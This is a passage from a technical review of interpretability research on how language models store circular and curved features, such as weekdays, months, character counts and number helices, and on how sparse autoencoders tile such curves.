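4. Build a new activation vector that the probe reads as c and that otherwise equals the average over all prompts.
5. Put this vector in place of the original and run the remaining layers.

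The new vector is

x* = x̄ + WᵀP⁺(c − PWx̄)

where x̄ is the average activation vector and P⁺, the pseudoinverse of P, maps a point in the plane back to the five components. (The printed formula has x̄ where the dimensions require PWx̄.) The original vector does not appear in the formula at all. This is deliberate, because a model may keep a second copy of the day elsewhere in the vector, and an unchanged copy could counteract the new position. The new position also comes only from the day's number, not from another prompt's activation vector.

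The researchers made 294 such replacements for weekdays and 1,584 for months, and measured the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the answer that the new day or month should produce. A negative average means the new answer's logit is higher on average. They compared the results with three baselines: replacing the whole activation vector with one from a prompt about the new day or month, replacing only its top five components, and replacing the whole vector with the average.

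In the early layers, setting the position on the circle worked almost as well as replacing the whole vector, especially for weekdays. It usually worked better than replacing the top five components, but that comparison is not quite fair because replacing only those components left the rest of the vector unchanged, including any second copy of the day. Starting at about layers 15 to 17, changing the day token had little effect because the model had already copied the day to the last token of the prompt, where it produces its answer.

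On their conference poster, Engels and colleagues conclude that "the circle is causal". That seems right for these prompts, because two numbers at the day token are enough to determine which day the later layers start from. But showing that the feature is irreducible in the interventional sense of the previous section would also require showing that one number is not enough. None of the three baselines tests this, because each replaces at least as much of the vector as the circle does.

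In layer 5 of Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues placed the point at 21 distances from the centre, from zero to twice the circle's radius, and at 100 angles, and recorded the top-ranked answer each time. The answer depended mainly on the angle, so the weekday task seems to use both dimensions of the plane, at least in this layer. If the later layers used only one direction in the plane, moving the point at right angles to that direction would never change the answer, and the regions with the same answer would be parallel strips.

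A second experiment connects the circle in these prompts to the one in the dictionary. The ordinary circular probe comes from 49 very similar sentences, whereas the layer 8 autoencoder for Mistral 7B was trained on more than a billion tokens of mixed text. Engels and colleagues projected the activation vectors for the weekday prompts into the plane of the autoencoder's weekday cluster, found a circle there too, and fitted a probe within that plane. In layer 8, the average logit difference was −2.01 with this probe and −2.58 with the ordinary one. When they applied both layer 8 probes to layer 6, the ordinary probe no longer worked (0.03), but the one from the autoencoder's plane still gave −2.32. The model therefore uses the plane that the unlabelled search found, and this plane seems less tied to a particular layer than the one fitted to the prompts.

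All of this concerns one kind of question. If a prompt instead asked whether a shop that closes at weekends is open on a given day, the later layers might need only the one direction that separates Saturday and Sunday from the other days. The circle would then act as a two-dimensional variable in one task and a one-dimensional variable in another.

### Addition in base 10

The interventions show that the model gets the starting day from the circle, but not how it adds the duration. A natural guess is that it rotates the point, by two-sevenths of a turn for two days. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral 7B. They took the activation vectors at the last token in layer 25, removed everything a regression could predict from the starting day and the duration separately, and found that the remainder formed a clear circle ordered by the answer. They suggested that the model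 might use trigonometry to combine the two inputs, as small networks trained only on modular addition do.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) did not find rotation in Llama 3.1 8B, a later version of one of the two models. This model is much better at counting days and months, with 92% correct on weekdays and 82% on months for durations within one cycle, although the prompts are worded differently. As before, circular probes recovered the day at its own token across the layers. But at the last token, the model combined the starting day and the duration at layer 18, and probes could not reliably find a circle for the answer there until layers 22 to 25.

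For "six months after August", the model adds 6 and 8 at layer 18 to get 14, and only later turns 14 into February. Feucht and colleagues tested this by exchanging small parts of the activation vectors between prompts. When they moved the relevant part from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they moved it from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14 (or, strangely, 114) and never a month. If the model had rotated a point around a twelve-month circle, 14 and 2 would have been the same position, and the model could not have told them apart in the addition prompt.

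They also located 28 neurons in layer 18 that perform most of this computation for numbers, weekdays, months and hours alike. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%.

This is consistent with the earlier interventions, which changed the day token in early layers. The model could read "August" from its place on the circle, convert it to 8, and do the rest with numbers. But it weakens the stronger claim by Engels and colleagues that the circles are "the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks", at least for Llama 3.1 8B. Feucht and colleagues studied only this model, and they had to exaggerate the number representation tenfold to steer its answers, so other parts of the activation vector probably contribute.

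The model still seems to calculate with multidimensional features. It stores the sum as positions on several circles with periods such as 5, 10 and 20, and each position gives the remainder after dividing the sum by that circle's period. These circles represent numbers in general, and none has a period of seven or twelve.

### Between Monday and Tuesday

The seven weekdays normally sit at the corners of a heptagon on the weekday circle. Engels and colleagues asked whether Mistral 7B could also use the space between them, since late Monday is close to Tuesday. They gave the model phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and projected the layer 30 activation vectors at the day token onto the plane of the seven unmodified weekdays. The early versions moved towards the previous day and the late versions towards the next. "Morning" and "evening" had similar effects.

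A filled circle would be a clearer case of irreducibility than a heptagon, because it passes on both readings of the mixture clause. Engels and colleagues note that continuity would also lower the mixture index. However, phrases like "very late on Monday", which show that a model can place a point between two corners, are so rare in ordinary text that they would hardly change the distribution the index measures.

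Steering experiments may be weaker evidence for continuity than they first seemed. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, fitted a smooth closed curve through the average activation vectors for the seven weekday answers in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved the activation vector along the curve from Monday to Thursday, probability passed smoothly through Tuesday and Wednesday, whereas moving it in a straight line made probability jump between days that are not neighbours. But layer 28 is close to the output, so a gradual change there may just become a gradual change in the probabilities of seven words.

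Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the steering from layer 2 of the same model and found that the output changed in steps instead. It changed little while the point was near a weekday, then quickly on the way to the next. They also measured how strongly a small push at each position in the plane affected layer 28. The effect was weakest at the seven weekdays and along the rays through them, which are the spokes of the title. Other work has linked such insensitive regions to naturally occurring activation vectors, although Gupta and colleagues caution that this link is not fully understood. Part of the pattern came from the logits of the weekday names, since it weakened but did not vanish when they excluded those names from the output.

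Their results on time of day are more relevant to the continuity test. They reproduced the shifts Engels and colleagues had seen, but with explicit clock times the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. The model mostly stored the hour in a direction almost perpendicular to the weekday plane. In prompts that required an hour as the answer, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the day token halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push outside the plane, in the direction from early to late, changed it by one to two hours.

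The shifts are real, but there is little reason to think they encode the time. The comparison is not exact, since Engels and colleagues looked at a very late layer of Mistral 7B, but the non-temporal controls are still a serious problem for their interpretation.

Gupta and colleagues checked two other ways the gaps might fill up, one of which was uncertainty. With sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation vector stayed near one day's spoke and moved inwards, rather than along the arc between the two days. Its radius was 21% to 27% smaller when the sentence favoured neither day. This fits the cone described earlier, in which distance along a ray represents the feature's strength.

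The other was ordinary web text, in 32,799 excerpts that each ended in a weekday. The points for each day were spread so widely that they seemed to fill the circle. When the researchers replaced the final day of an excerpt with each of the other six, all seven points usually moved together. Subtracting the average of the seven reduced the spread from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius and left seven distinct clusters. The subtraction would not have removed a rotation that turned every day forward by the same angle, so the method could have detected a large continuous time signal if there had been one.

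This is good evidence that weekday names occupy seven separate places rather than a continuous ring. It does not show that the gaps are always empty, because every excerpt ended in a weekday name. That excluded the "weekend" tokens that Engels and colleagues found between Saturday and Sunday, and would also exclude anything like "winter" between December and January. Still, a few extra words would not make the ring continuous, and weekdays are a poor place to look for a continuum because there are only seven weekday names. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous quantities, such as colour, to future work.

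## Whether a single quantity stored along a curve is one feature

For testing whether a model can store a continuous quantity along a curve, the number of characters since the last line break is a better example than the weekdays, because it takes more than a hundred values and does not appear in the text. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) traces how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku computes this number and uses it to predict where lines end.

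### Character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Emails, source code and court rulings often have a fixed line width. To predict the next token in such text, a model has to work out whether the next word fits on the line. Tokens vary in length and the model receives them as ID numbers, so it has to learn each token's length and add up the lengths. Gurnee and colleagues wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability.

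A linear regression on the activation vectors after layer 1 recovers the character count with an R² of 0.985. A regression can fit this well whether the count lies along one direction or along a curve that advances steadily along one axis while bending in others. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged the layer 2 vectors for each count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the 150 averages. Six components held 95% of the variance, and in the first three the averages form a twisting curve that resembles a helix. So the curve has an intrinsic dimension of one and a span dimension of about six.

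Gurnee and colleagues first noticed the character count through the latents of a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that reconstructs several layers together. Ten of its ten million latents vary smoothly with the count. Each is active over a limited range, called its receptive field. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. For most counts, two latents are active at once, and the receptive fields widen as the count grows. The researchers compare these latents to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place. Adding up the ten latents' contributions gives a curve close to the real one, with slight kinks near the decoder directions.

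The cosine similarities between the average vectors show a pattern that Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. Vectors for nearby counts are similar, vectors for more distant counts point in partly opposite directions, and at still greater distances the similarity rises again. A simple curve of our own shows how this happens:

p(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, cos 3θ, sin 3θ) / √3

Every point on this curve has length one, and two points an angle Δ apart have a cosine similarity of (cos Δ + cos 2Δ + cos 3Δ)/3. The similarity falls from 1 at 0 degrees to −0.44 at 74 degrees, rises to just above zero near 127 degrees, and falls again to −0.33 at 180 degrees. With more frequencies, we could make it fall to zero and stay there, but that would take more dimensions.

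Gurnee and colleagues also produced ringing with a simple physical model. They simulated 100 points on a sphere in six-dimensional space, where each point attracted its six closest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others. The points settled into a curve with the same kind of ringing, and in three dimensions the curve looked like the seam of a baseball. The simulation shows that ringing appears when many ordered points are confined to a few dimensions. It does not establish whether training exerts similar forces on a real model.

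### Comparing the count with the line width

The count is useful only if the model can compare it with the line width, which it stores on the line-break tokens along a similar curve. Attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, make this comparison. A head multiplies the current token's vector by one matrix and each earlier token's vector by another. It then gives the most weight to the earlier token whose result has the largest dot product with the current token's result.

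In what Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, these matrices twist one curve relative to the other, so that a count of i lines up with a width slightly greater than i. The dot product is then largest when the line is nearly full, whatever its width. Twisting the curve this way requires a linear map that slides it along itself. Our example curve has such a map, which moves every point forward by α by rotating the first pair of coordinates by α, the second by 2α and the third by 3α. Curves from the physical simulation generally don't have one. The real curve is close to one made of sines and cosines, which explain at most 10% less variance than the same number of principal components.

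A single boundary head cannot tell 5 remaining characters from 17, because its output is similar in both cases. The model uses several heads with different offsets, and the sum of their outputs follows a two-dimensional curve on which all the values are distinct. Near the end of the model, the number of remaining characters and the length of the predicted next word lie in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that do not.

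Gurnee and colleagues found that deleting the six-dimensional subspace in an early layer made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. They also took a prompt with 42 characters on the current line and swapped in the average vectors for other counts, changing only these six dimensions on the last two tokens in three early layers. This was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

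The tests show that six dimensions are enough, but they don't show that one is too few, which the interventional definition of a multidimensional feature requires. The boundary heads provide a better argument that one dimension isn't enough. If the count and the width each lay along a single direction, the dot product would just multiply the two numbers, so it would grow steadily along the line instead of peaking just before the end.

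### A curve or ten latents

We can describe the count as a position on a curve, where the distance from zero shows how confident the model is, or as a family of ten discrete features, where the count depends on which are active and how strongly. Both descriptions account for the same activation vectors, apart from the reconstruction error. Both can also describe the computation, since we can write the twist in a boundary head as a table of weights between count latents and width latents.

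Gurnee and colleagues treat the discrete and curve descriptions as complementary, but they think the curve gives a simpler explanation. They call the extra parts and interactions in the discrete description a "complexity tax". However, fitting a curve requires knowing which quantity to look for. Their first attempt, without latents, went badly because they trained probes for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly.

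If the ten latents were the only natural way to divide the curve, the case for treating each one as a separate feature would be stronger. Gurnee and colleagues found very similar receptive fields, with the same gradual widening, in dictionaries of different sizes, and concluded that this tiling is "in some sense canonical". They suggest that the start of the line anchors the tiling.

This is useful evidence against the worry that a larger dictionary would simply cut the curve into ever finer pieces, but it is weaker evidence about the model. Dictionaries trained in the same way could agree because they share a training objective, and an anchor at the start of the line would not explain a preferred tiling of a circle, which has no start. The latents also changed somewhat. In one case, three latents covered the same stretch of about 20 to 45 characters, with one active at all line widths, another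 mainly on wide lines, and a third mainly near the end of the line. The boundary heads line up every count with a slightly larger width, so the ten places where the latents peak seem to have no special role in that computation.

### Why a model would bend a number

One reason to store a number along a curve instead of a straight line is resolution. If a model stored counts from 1 to 150 at equal intervals along a ray from zero, the longest vector would be 150 times as long as the shortest. Models normalise their activation vectors before using them, which would remove most of these differences in length. An arc avoids this problem by keeping all the vectors equally long, but it has to fit 150 counts into at most one turn. Adding ripples lengthens the curve. Our example curve is 2.16 times as long as a circle of the same radius, so neighbouring counts are 2.16 times as far apart. The ripples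 require four more dimensions and introduce some ringing, but the curve still uses far fewer dimensions than giving each count its own.

According to *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, the curve also bends because bending lets the next layer read more functions of the quantity with a single dot product. On a straight line, a dot product can only return the quantity rescaled and shifted, so it cannot return a value that is high between 40 and 50 characters and low everywhere else. The curve has to span p + 2 dimensions to make every polynomial up to degree p readable while keeping all vectors the same length.

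A curve can bend without distorting the quantity it stores. The same paper proves that if the cosine similarity of nearby points depends only on the distance between their values, then distances along the curve are proportional to distances between values. For dates of the year in an OpenAI text-embedding model, these two distances had a correlation of 0.97. For the years in GPT-2 the correlation was 0.99, but only after replacing each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release. The weekday and month loops in Mistral 7B also bend into a third dimension, which is not visible in a plot of two principal components.

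Curves can also bend when no computation needs them to. Karkada and colleagues proved that the symmetry behind the calendar circles makes each principal component of the word embeddings a wave. If the co-occurrence of two words also fades exponentially with the time between them, the n-th wave has the amplitude

aₙ = √( 2σ / (1 + σ²kₙ²) )

where kₙ is its frequency and σ sets how slowly co-occurrence fades. The slowest waves are the largest, so the first two components show a circle or an open arc and the later ones add ripples. For months, when co-occurrence fades slowly, the second wave is about half as large as the first. Years have a beginning and an end, so their curve stays open. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetries and uses it to explain why some models place celestial objects on a sphere.

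These word statistics may be enough to explain the curves for months and years, although the proofs cover only word-embedding models. But the text contains no words for character counts, so the model has to build that curve from the outputs of several attention heads. This makes resolution and readability more plausible explanations for that curve.

Some ordered concepts are less curved. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) found that size adjectives in a language model lie roughly along a line in rank order, with "enormous" and "gigantic" at one end.

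### An argument that curved quantities are irreducible

A feature is irreducible under the definition by Engels and colleagues if no rotation and shift splits it into parts that are independent or never occur together. We can argue that any quantity stored along a curve passes this test. The argument is ours, and it has three premises:

1. The feature's points lie exactly on a connected curve that spans at least two dimensions, with no noise.
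2. The probability density along the curve is continuous and positive, so there are no gaps and no single point has a probability above zero.
3. No part of the curve with positive probability lies in a flat subspace smaller than the one the whole curve spans.

Suppose the feature were separable, so that its coordinates split into independent parts a and b. If the values (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂) both occur, then (a₁, b₂) and (a₂, b₁) must occur too, so the possible values form something like a rectangle. Neither part can be constant, because the curve would then lie in a smaller flat subspace, and each part varies without gaps because the curve is connected. The points would therefore have to fill a two-dimensional patch, which a curve cannot do, so the feature is not separable.

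If the feature were a mixture, then under the printed formula a positive share of the points would lie exactly where b = 0, which is a smaller flat subspace. On the stricter reading, all the points would lie in two perpendicular flat subspaces, at least one of which would contain a positive share. The third premise rules out both cases, so the curve is irreducible on both readings, unlike the heptagon of weekdays.

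The premise that fails most obviously is the absence of noise. Without noise, the separability index is infinite for any curve that satisfies the premises, no matter how slightly it bends, because one coordinate leaves only a few possible values for the other. Noise makes the verdict a matter of degree. For example, take a quantity t spread evenly between −1 and 1 and stored at (t, 0.1t²), a nearly straight arc. If each coordinate has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the standard limit on the capacity of a noisy channel gives

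S ≤ ½ log₂(1 + 0.00089/σ²)

With σ = 0.1, the index is at most 0.06 bits, so the feature is almost separable. With σ = 0.01, the limit rises to 1.65 bits. Whether the curve counts as one feature therefore depends on the size of the bend relative to the noise, and the definition doesn't say how large this ratio must be. The character-count curve is probably well past any sensible threshold, since it needs six dimensions and probe estimates of the count are off by only about 5 characters out of 150.

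The mixture index also handles slight bends poorly. We calculate that the noiseless arc scores about 0.43 at ε = 0.1, compared with 0.22 for a circle, and making the bend shallower does not change this. An open curve can therefore meet the definition of irreducible and still look rather like a mixture.

The second premise is also false for character counts, because counts are whole numbers. This makes the feature a mixture under the printed formula. On the stricter reading it is not a mixture, because if the curve's points are in general position, two perpendicular flat subspaces can contain at most eight of the 150. An error of 5 characters is much larger than the gap between neighbouring counts, so noise helps by making their clouds overlap and fill in the curve, whereas the weekday clusters stay separate.

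The third premise fails for a curve with a straight stretch. Suppose a model stored temperature along an L-shaped curve, with one arm for temperatures below freezing and the other for temperatures above. At least one coordinate is zero at every point, so the feature is a mixture on both readings, even though temperature is a single quantity and the curve is connected. That classification may be correct, because the model would in effect have separate features for cold and heat. If the arms met at a 135° angle instead, the feature would be a mixture only under the printed formula.

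A feature usually varies in strength as well as in position along the curve, which turns the curve into a cone. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* removes this extra dimension by scaling every vector to length one, but any conclusion about whether the quantity is one feature then applies only to the directions of the vectors.

### Two angles, a hundred years and a helix

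The argument depends on the feature having only one intrinsic dimension. A torus, the surface traced out by two independent angles, shows why. If a model stores the angles θ and φ as

(cos θ, sin θ, cos φ, sin φ)

then the first two coordinates are independent of the last two. The feature splits into two circles, each of which is irreducible. But the same angles could also be coordinates on the surface of a doughnut in three dimensions. No rotation makes the coordinates independent there, so the feature is irreducible, although the model represents the same two quantities with the same distribution. Latitude and longitude have the same problem. They are separable on a flat map if places are evenly spread, but not on a globe.

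One could similarly ask whether a single quantity, such as a year in the twentieth century, is really two features, the decade and the last digit. These are exactly independent if all years are equally common, or if each year is mentioned a fixed percentage more often than the one before. In real text they are probably close to independent, apart from years such as 1945 that are mentioned unusually often.

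Under these criteria, whether the year is one feature depends on how the model stores it. If the decade and the last digit had perpendicular subspaces, the feature would be separable, and moving from 1959 to 1960 would change both parts at once. If the years lay on a single smooth curve, 1959 and 1960 would be neighbours, and no rotation would separate the decade from the last digit. GPT-2's years seem to lie on such a curve. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* reports a rank correlation of over 0.99 between their order along the curve and their order in time. However, this measurement used only the part of the activation vector that the cluster of year latents reconstructs, so a separate component for the last digit could lie outside it.

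The hardest case is the representation of numbers that Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found in three mid-sized models: GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They model the activation vector for a number a between 0 and 99 as a linear map of

[ a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) ] for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

where all four periods share the one linear term. They call this a generalized helix. It has nine coordinates, one of which is always zero for whole numbers. The parts with different periods are mostly perpendicular.

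In GPT-J, replacing an activation vector with its helix fit raised the logit of the correct sum by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the full vector and 6.13 for a fit with the same number of principal components. This is strong evidence that the model uses the helix for addition. For multiplication by 1.5, the principal component fit did better (6.65 against 5.16), so the helix is probably not the whole representation.

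Our argument applies to the helix as a smooth curve, so the curve is irreducible. But the data contain only whole numbers, so part of the helix can be split. The period-2 part stores whether a number is even, and the period-5 part stores its remainder after division by 5. If all integers from 0 to 99 are equally likely, each of the ten combinations occurs ten times, so the two parts are independent. Together they form a pentagonal prism, where parity determines the pentagon (upper or lower) and the remainder determines the corner. If the parts are perpendicular, this three-dimensional feature is separable.

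Parity and the remainder modulo 5 are separable on their own, but they become inseparable once the model also stores the last digit on a period-10 circle, because the last digit determines both. This happens even though the circle adds no new information about the number. With the circle included, the representation has ten equally likely points in five dimensions. To make it separable, a rotation would have to produce one part with two values and an independent part with five, and we checked that no rotation does this.

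The linear term contains both the number's rough size and its last digit, but the last digit accounts for only 1% of the term's variance. Without noise, that 1% would be enough to identify the digit exactly, which is 3.3 bits of information. If noise blurred the linear and period-100 parts by about five units, they would contain almost no information about the last digit, and the helix would nearly separate into one part for size and another for the last digit.

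The definition therefore classifies the whole helix, some of its parts, and the same helix with noise differently. We think the parts matter more here, because different tasks can use different ones. For example, deciding whether a number is even needs only the part that encodes parity. The curve also breaks at 100, where the main linear component in GPT-J jumps. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the model represents three-digit numbers differently, so there may be no single connected curve for all numbers.

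### Character counts and other ordered quantities in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated the character-count analysis in several families of open models. The researchers wrapped 1,000 documents at 150 characters and measured how often each model predicted a line break where one belonged, how well a linear probe recovered the count at the best layer, and how much of the average vectors' variance lay in three principal components.

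| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best probe R² | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8% | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| Pythia 160M | 36.1% | 0.74 | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (four sizes) | 0.36 | 78.8% |

Models other than Claude also have the curve. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, T-Tech found latents with hill-shaped receptive fields whose peaks cover nearly the whole line, and the space these latents span contains most of the curve. GPT-2 has only a weak version, and even its largest size is far worse at line breaks than the much smaller Pythia 410M. T-Tech attributes this to the training data. Storing the count is not the same as using it, since probes on the two Pythia models do about equally well but the larger model predicts far more line breaks.

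These curves need about three dimensions instead of six. Probe accuracy also peaks later, never in the first two layers. But T-Tech used only one line width, so the characters already on the line and the characters remaining always add up to 150, and the probes and latents could be tracking either count. The Claude study varied the width, which separates the two counts. It also included interventions, whereas T-Tech's probe results are correlational.

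Results for other ordered quantities are more mixed. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) studied how two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3 4B represent bracket nesting depth, Python indentation, the row and column of a table cell, and the size of numbers. They averaged the activation vectors for each value, as in the character-count study, and counted the principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance. Bracket depth and table columns needed one component, indentation two or three, table rows one to four, and the size of numbers four or five.

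The number of components needed to explain a representation's variance measures the dimension of the space it spans, not its intrinsic dimension. Bassi and Tomar interpret a single component as a clean one-dimensional manifold like the one for character counts, but the character-count curve needs six components for 95% of the variance, so it would look high-dimensional by this measure. A quantity that needs only one component is nearly straight and may not be a multidimensional feature at all. Two or three components for indentation are also compatible with a single curve.

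In Gemma 2 2B, the average vectors for bracket depths 2 to 10 point in almost the same direction, and depth 0 has a direction of its own. This looks more like a distinction between outside and inside brackets than a count of depth. The probes for depth reached at least 99% accuracy on their training examples but only 53% to 57% on new ones.

In their conference abstract, Bassi and Tomar describe their interventions as causal confirmation that these subspaces carry the relevant information. They swapped parts of activation vectors and measured whether a probe could still read the value. In the paper, they acknowledge that this test does not show whether the model's output depends on the subspace.

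Bassi and Tomar found no clean curve for the size of numbers. The averages did not follow the order of the values, and none of the 20 latents that varied most with size rose or fell steadily with it, at any layer tested in either Gemma model. This need not conflict with the helix. They grouped numbers by how many digits they have, and averaging over so many different numbers cancels most of the short-period circles. Their numbers also came from web text, where a number might be a price, a date or a page reference, rather than from sums.

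## Why a sparse dictionary covers a curve with many narrow latents

Engels and colleagues trained small ReLU autoencoders on points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1. The circle spans two dimensions, and an autoencoder with two latents had to use both on every point. It also had to shift the circle with its constant vector c, because positive amounts of two directions reach only the wedge between them. With ten latents, c was close to zero, the decoder directions spread out around the circle, and only some of the latents were active on any one point. Turning all ten directions by the same angle gives an equally good dictionary, so no one set of directions is the natural choice.

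Engels and colleagues attribute the many narrow latents to the sparsity penalty. If a dictionary had only two latents for the circle, both would have to be active whenever the feature was. The penalty discourages this, so the autoencoder learns many latents instead. This explanation is roughly right, but how much using many latents helps depends on what the penalty measures.

### One circle and n latents

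The calculations below are our own. They assume n unit-length decoder directions spaced at equal angles around the circle, and an encoder that always finds the best activations for them.

If only one latent may be active, as in a TopK autoencoder with k = 1, the best activation for a point at an angle φ from the nearest direction is cos φ. The reconstruction then misses the point by sin φ. No point is more than π/n from a direction, so the mean squared error is

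1/2 − (n/4π) sin(2π/n)

This falls quickly, from 0.18 with four latents to 0.0057 with 24. Finer tiling improves accuracy here.

An L1 penalty depends on the total activation, not on how many latents are active. Two neighbouring latents, separated by an angle α = 2π/n, can reproduce every point between them exactly. For a point at an angle φ from one of them, the two activations are sin(α − φ)/sin α and sin φ/sin α. Their sum, averaged over the circle, is

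tan(π/n) / (π/n)

Three latents are enough to reconstruct the circle exactly. Adding more only lowers the total activation, from 1.27 with four latents to 1.006 with 24. The total cannot fall below the circle's radius, which is 1, because each reconstruction is a sum of vectors whose lengths add up to at least the length of the sum. The two are equal only if all the vectors point the same way. With two latents, reconstructing the whole circle exactly after a shift requires an average total activation of at least 2.

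Training minimises the sum of error and penalty, so the best activations under L1 are slightly smaller than those that minimise error alone. The table gives the lowest mean loss achievable at λ = 0.1, the penalty weight that Engels and colleagues used. It also covers an L0 penalty, which adds λ for each active latent regardless of the size of its activation.

| Latents | Error with one active | Total activation, exact reconstruction | Lowest L1 loss | Lowest L0 loss |
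|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.293 | 1.654 | 0.156 | 0.180 |
| 4 | 0.182 | 1.273 | 0.122 | 0.173 |
| 8 | 0.050 | 1.055 | 0.103 | 0.146 |
| 24 | 0.0057 | 1.006 | 0.0980 | 0.106 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1 | 0.0975 | 0.100 |

With an L1 penalty, going from four latents to an unlimited number reduces the loss by about 20%, and nine-tenths of that reduction comes from the penalty term. Going beyond 24 latents reduces the loss by at most another half a percent. Finer tiling doesn't reduce the number of latents active at once. The best code has two active latents on about 95% of the circle, whether it uses 8 latents or 24.

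The argument by Engels and colleagues is about the number of active latents, so it fits an L0 penalty better. Once there are ten latents, each point is close enough to one of them that activating a second would reduce the reconstruction error by less than the added penalty of 0.1. The loss is then more than 40% lower than with three latents.

How a TopK autoencoder covers a circle depends on k, the number of latents that can be active at once. With k = 2, three directions can exactly reconstruct a circle that is the only feature present, so a fourth doesn't improve the reconstruction. In a language model, the same k latents have to cover every feature active on the token, so using one latent for the circle instead of two frees the other for another feature.

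### How far the splitting would go

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, works out the best dictionary under an L1 penalty when the number of latents is unlimited, again assuming ideal activations. If a point activates two latents with different directions, a new latent pointed straight at it could reproduce it equally well with less total activation. In the best dictionary, therefore, each point activates at most one latent, and two points can share a latent only if they lie on the same ray from the constant vector c.

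The smallest dictionary that reaches the lowest loss has one latent for each ray needed to pass through all the data points. Points within λ/2 of c need no latent. (Dorrell writes the penalty as 2λ, so his threshold is λ.) When the penalty is small, the best c is close to the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data.

A single quantity stored along a straight line through c never needs more than two latents. Dorrell trained a dictionary with 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, and only four of the latents were ever active. A circle has infinitely many rays from its centre, so a larger dictionary can always split it among more latents.

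By Dorrell's test, another latent can't reduce the loss if every reconstruction is within λ/2 of its point. In our circle with n latents, the error is λ/2 divided by cos(π/n) wherever two latents are active. This exceeds λ/2 by 41% with four latents and by 0.9% with 24, so another latent always reduces the loss, but by less and less.

The same reasoning applies to the idealised weekday heptagon, which has seven rays. Seven latents, one per day, reach the minimum loss, and an eighth would stay unused. The autoencoder would learn these seven latents whether the model represented the days as seven separate features or as positions on one circle. So a latent for Tuesday is weak evidence that Tuesday is a separate feature.

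Tiling doesn't prove curvature either. In a language model, all features share one constant vector c, and a straight line that misses c also crosses many rays from c. Suppose c is at zero and a quantity t, spread evenly between −1 and 1, is stored at (1, t). Two latents pointing at the ends of this line reconstruct it exactly, and their total activation is 1.41 everywhere. Unlimited latents would lower the average to 1.15. The penalty favours tiling this line almost as strongly as tiling a circle, even though the line has a span dimension of one.

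Dorrell's results describe an ideal that no trained autoencoder reaches. In the extreme case, the best dictionary has a latent for every data point, but in a real dictionary many features share a limited number of latents. His analysis also leaves out the encoder.

### What the encoder allows

The encoder of a standard autoencoder is a single layer, so it can't search for the best latent activations. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) describes the resulting limits using each latent's receptive field, the set of activation vectors on which it is active. For a ReLU latent, this is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary. The same is true for JumpReLU, which sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves higher values unchanged. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k largest latent activations, so each latent's receptive field also depends on the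 other latents. It is a union of pyramids with their tips at zero, or a set of wedges in two dimensions.

A straight line cuts a single arc out of a circle, so half-spaces are compatible with tiling as long as the radius is fixed. Within its arc, a ReLU latent's activation follows a cosine with the bottom cut off:

zᵢ = ReLU(A cos(θ − θᵢ) − t)

where θᵢ is the middle of the arc, A sets the height and t is the threshold. This curve has a rounded top. The ideal activations above have a sharp peak at each decoder direction instead, so a ReLU encoder can't produce them exactly.

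The rounded top makes the arcs overlap more. For closely spaced latents, we calculate that if each arc ended exactly at the neighbouring decoder directions, the reconstruction would be about 50% longer midway between two directions than at either of them. Extending every arc to 1.3 times the spacing cuts this variation to about 10%, but a third latent then becomes active near each direction. The total activation for 24 latents is then about 1.2% above the minimum, instead of 0.6%. Some of the overlap between neighbouring latents may therefore come from the encoder, even if the quantity itself has no overlapping categories.

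Varying strength is a bigger problem for half-spaces. At a fixed strength, a line can cut off any single corner of the heptagon formed by the days of the week, so it isn't quite true that flat boundaries cannot separate the calendar circles, as Hindupur and colleagues say. But if strength ranges from 0.5 to 2, a Tuesday of strength about 1.25 lies on the segment between a Monday and a Wednesday of strength 2, and no line can separate it from both. A wedge can, because it depends only on the angle.

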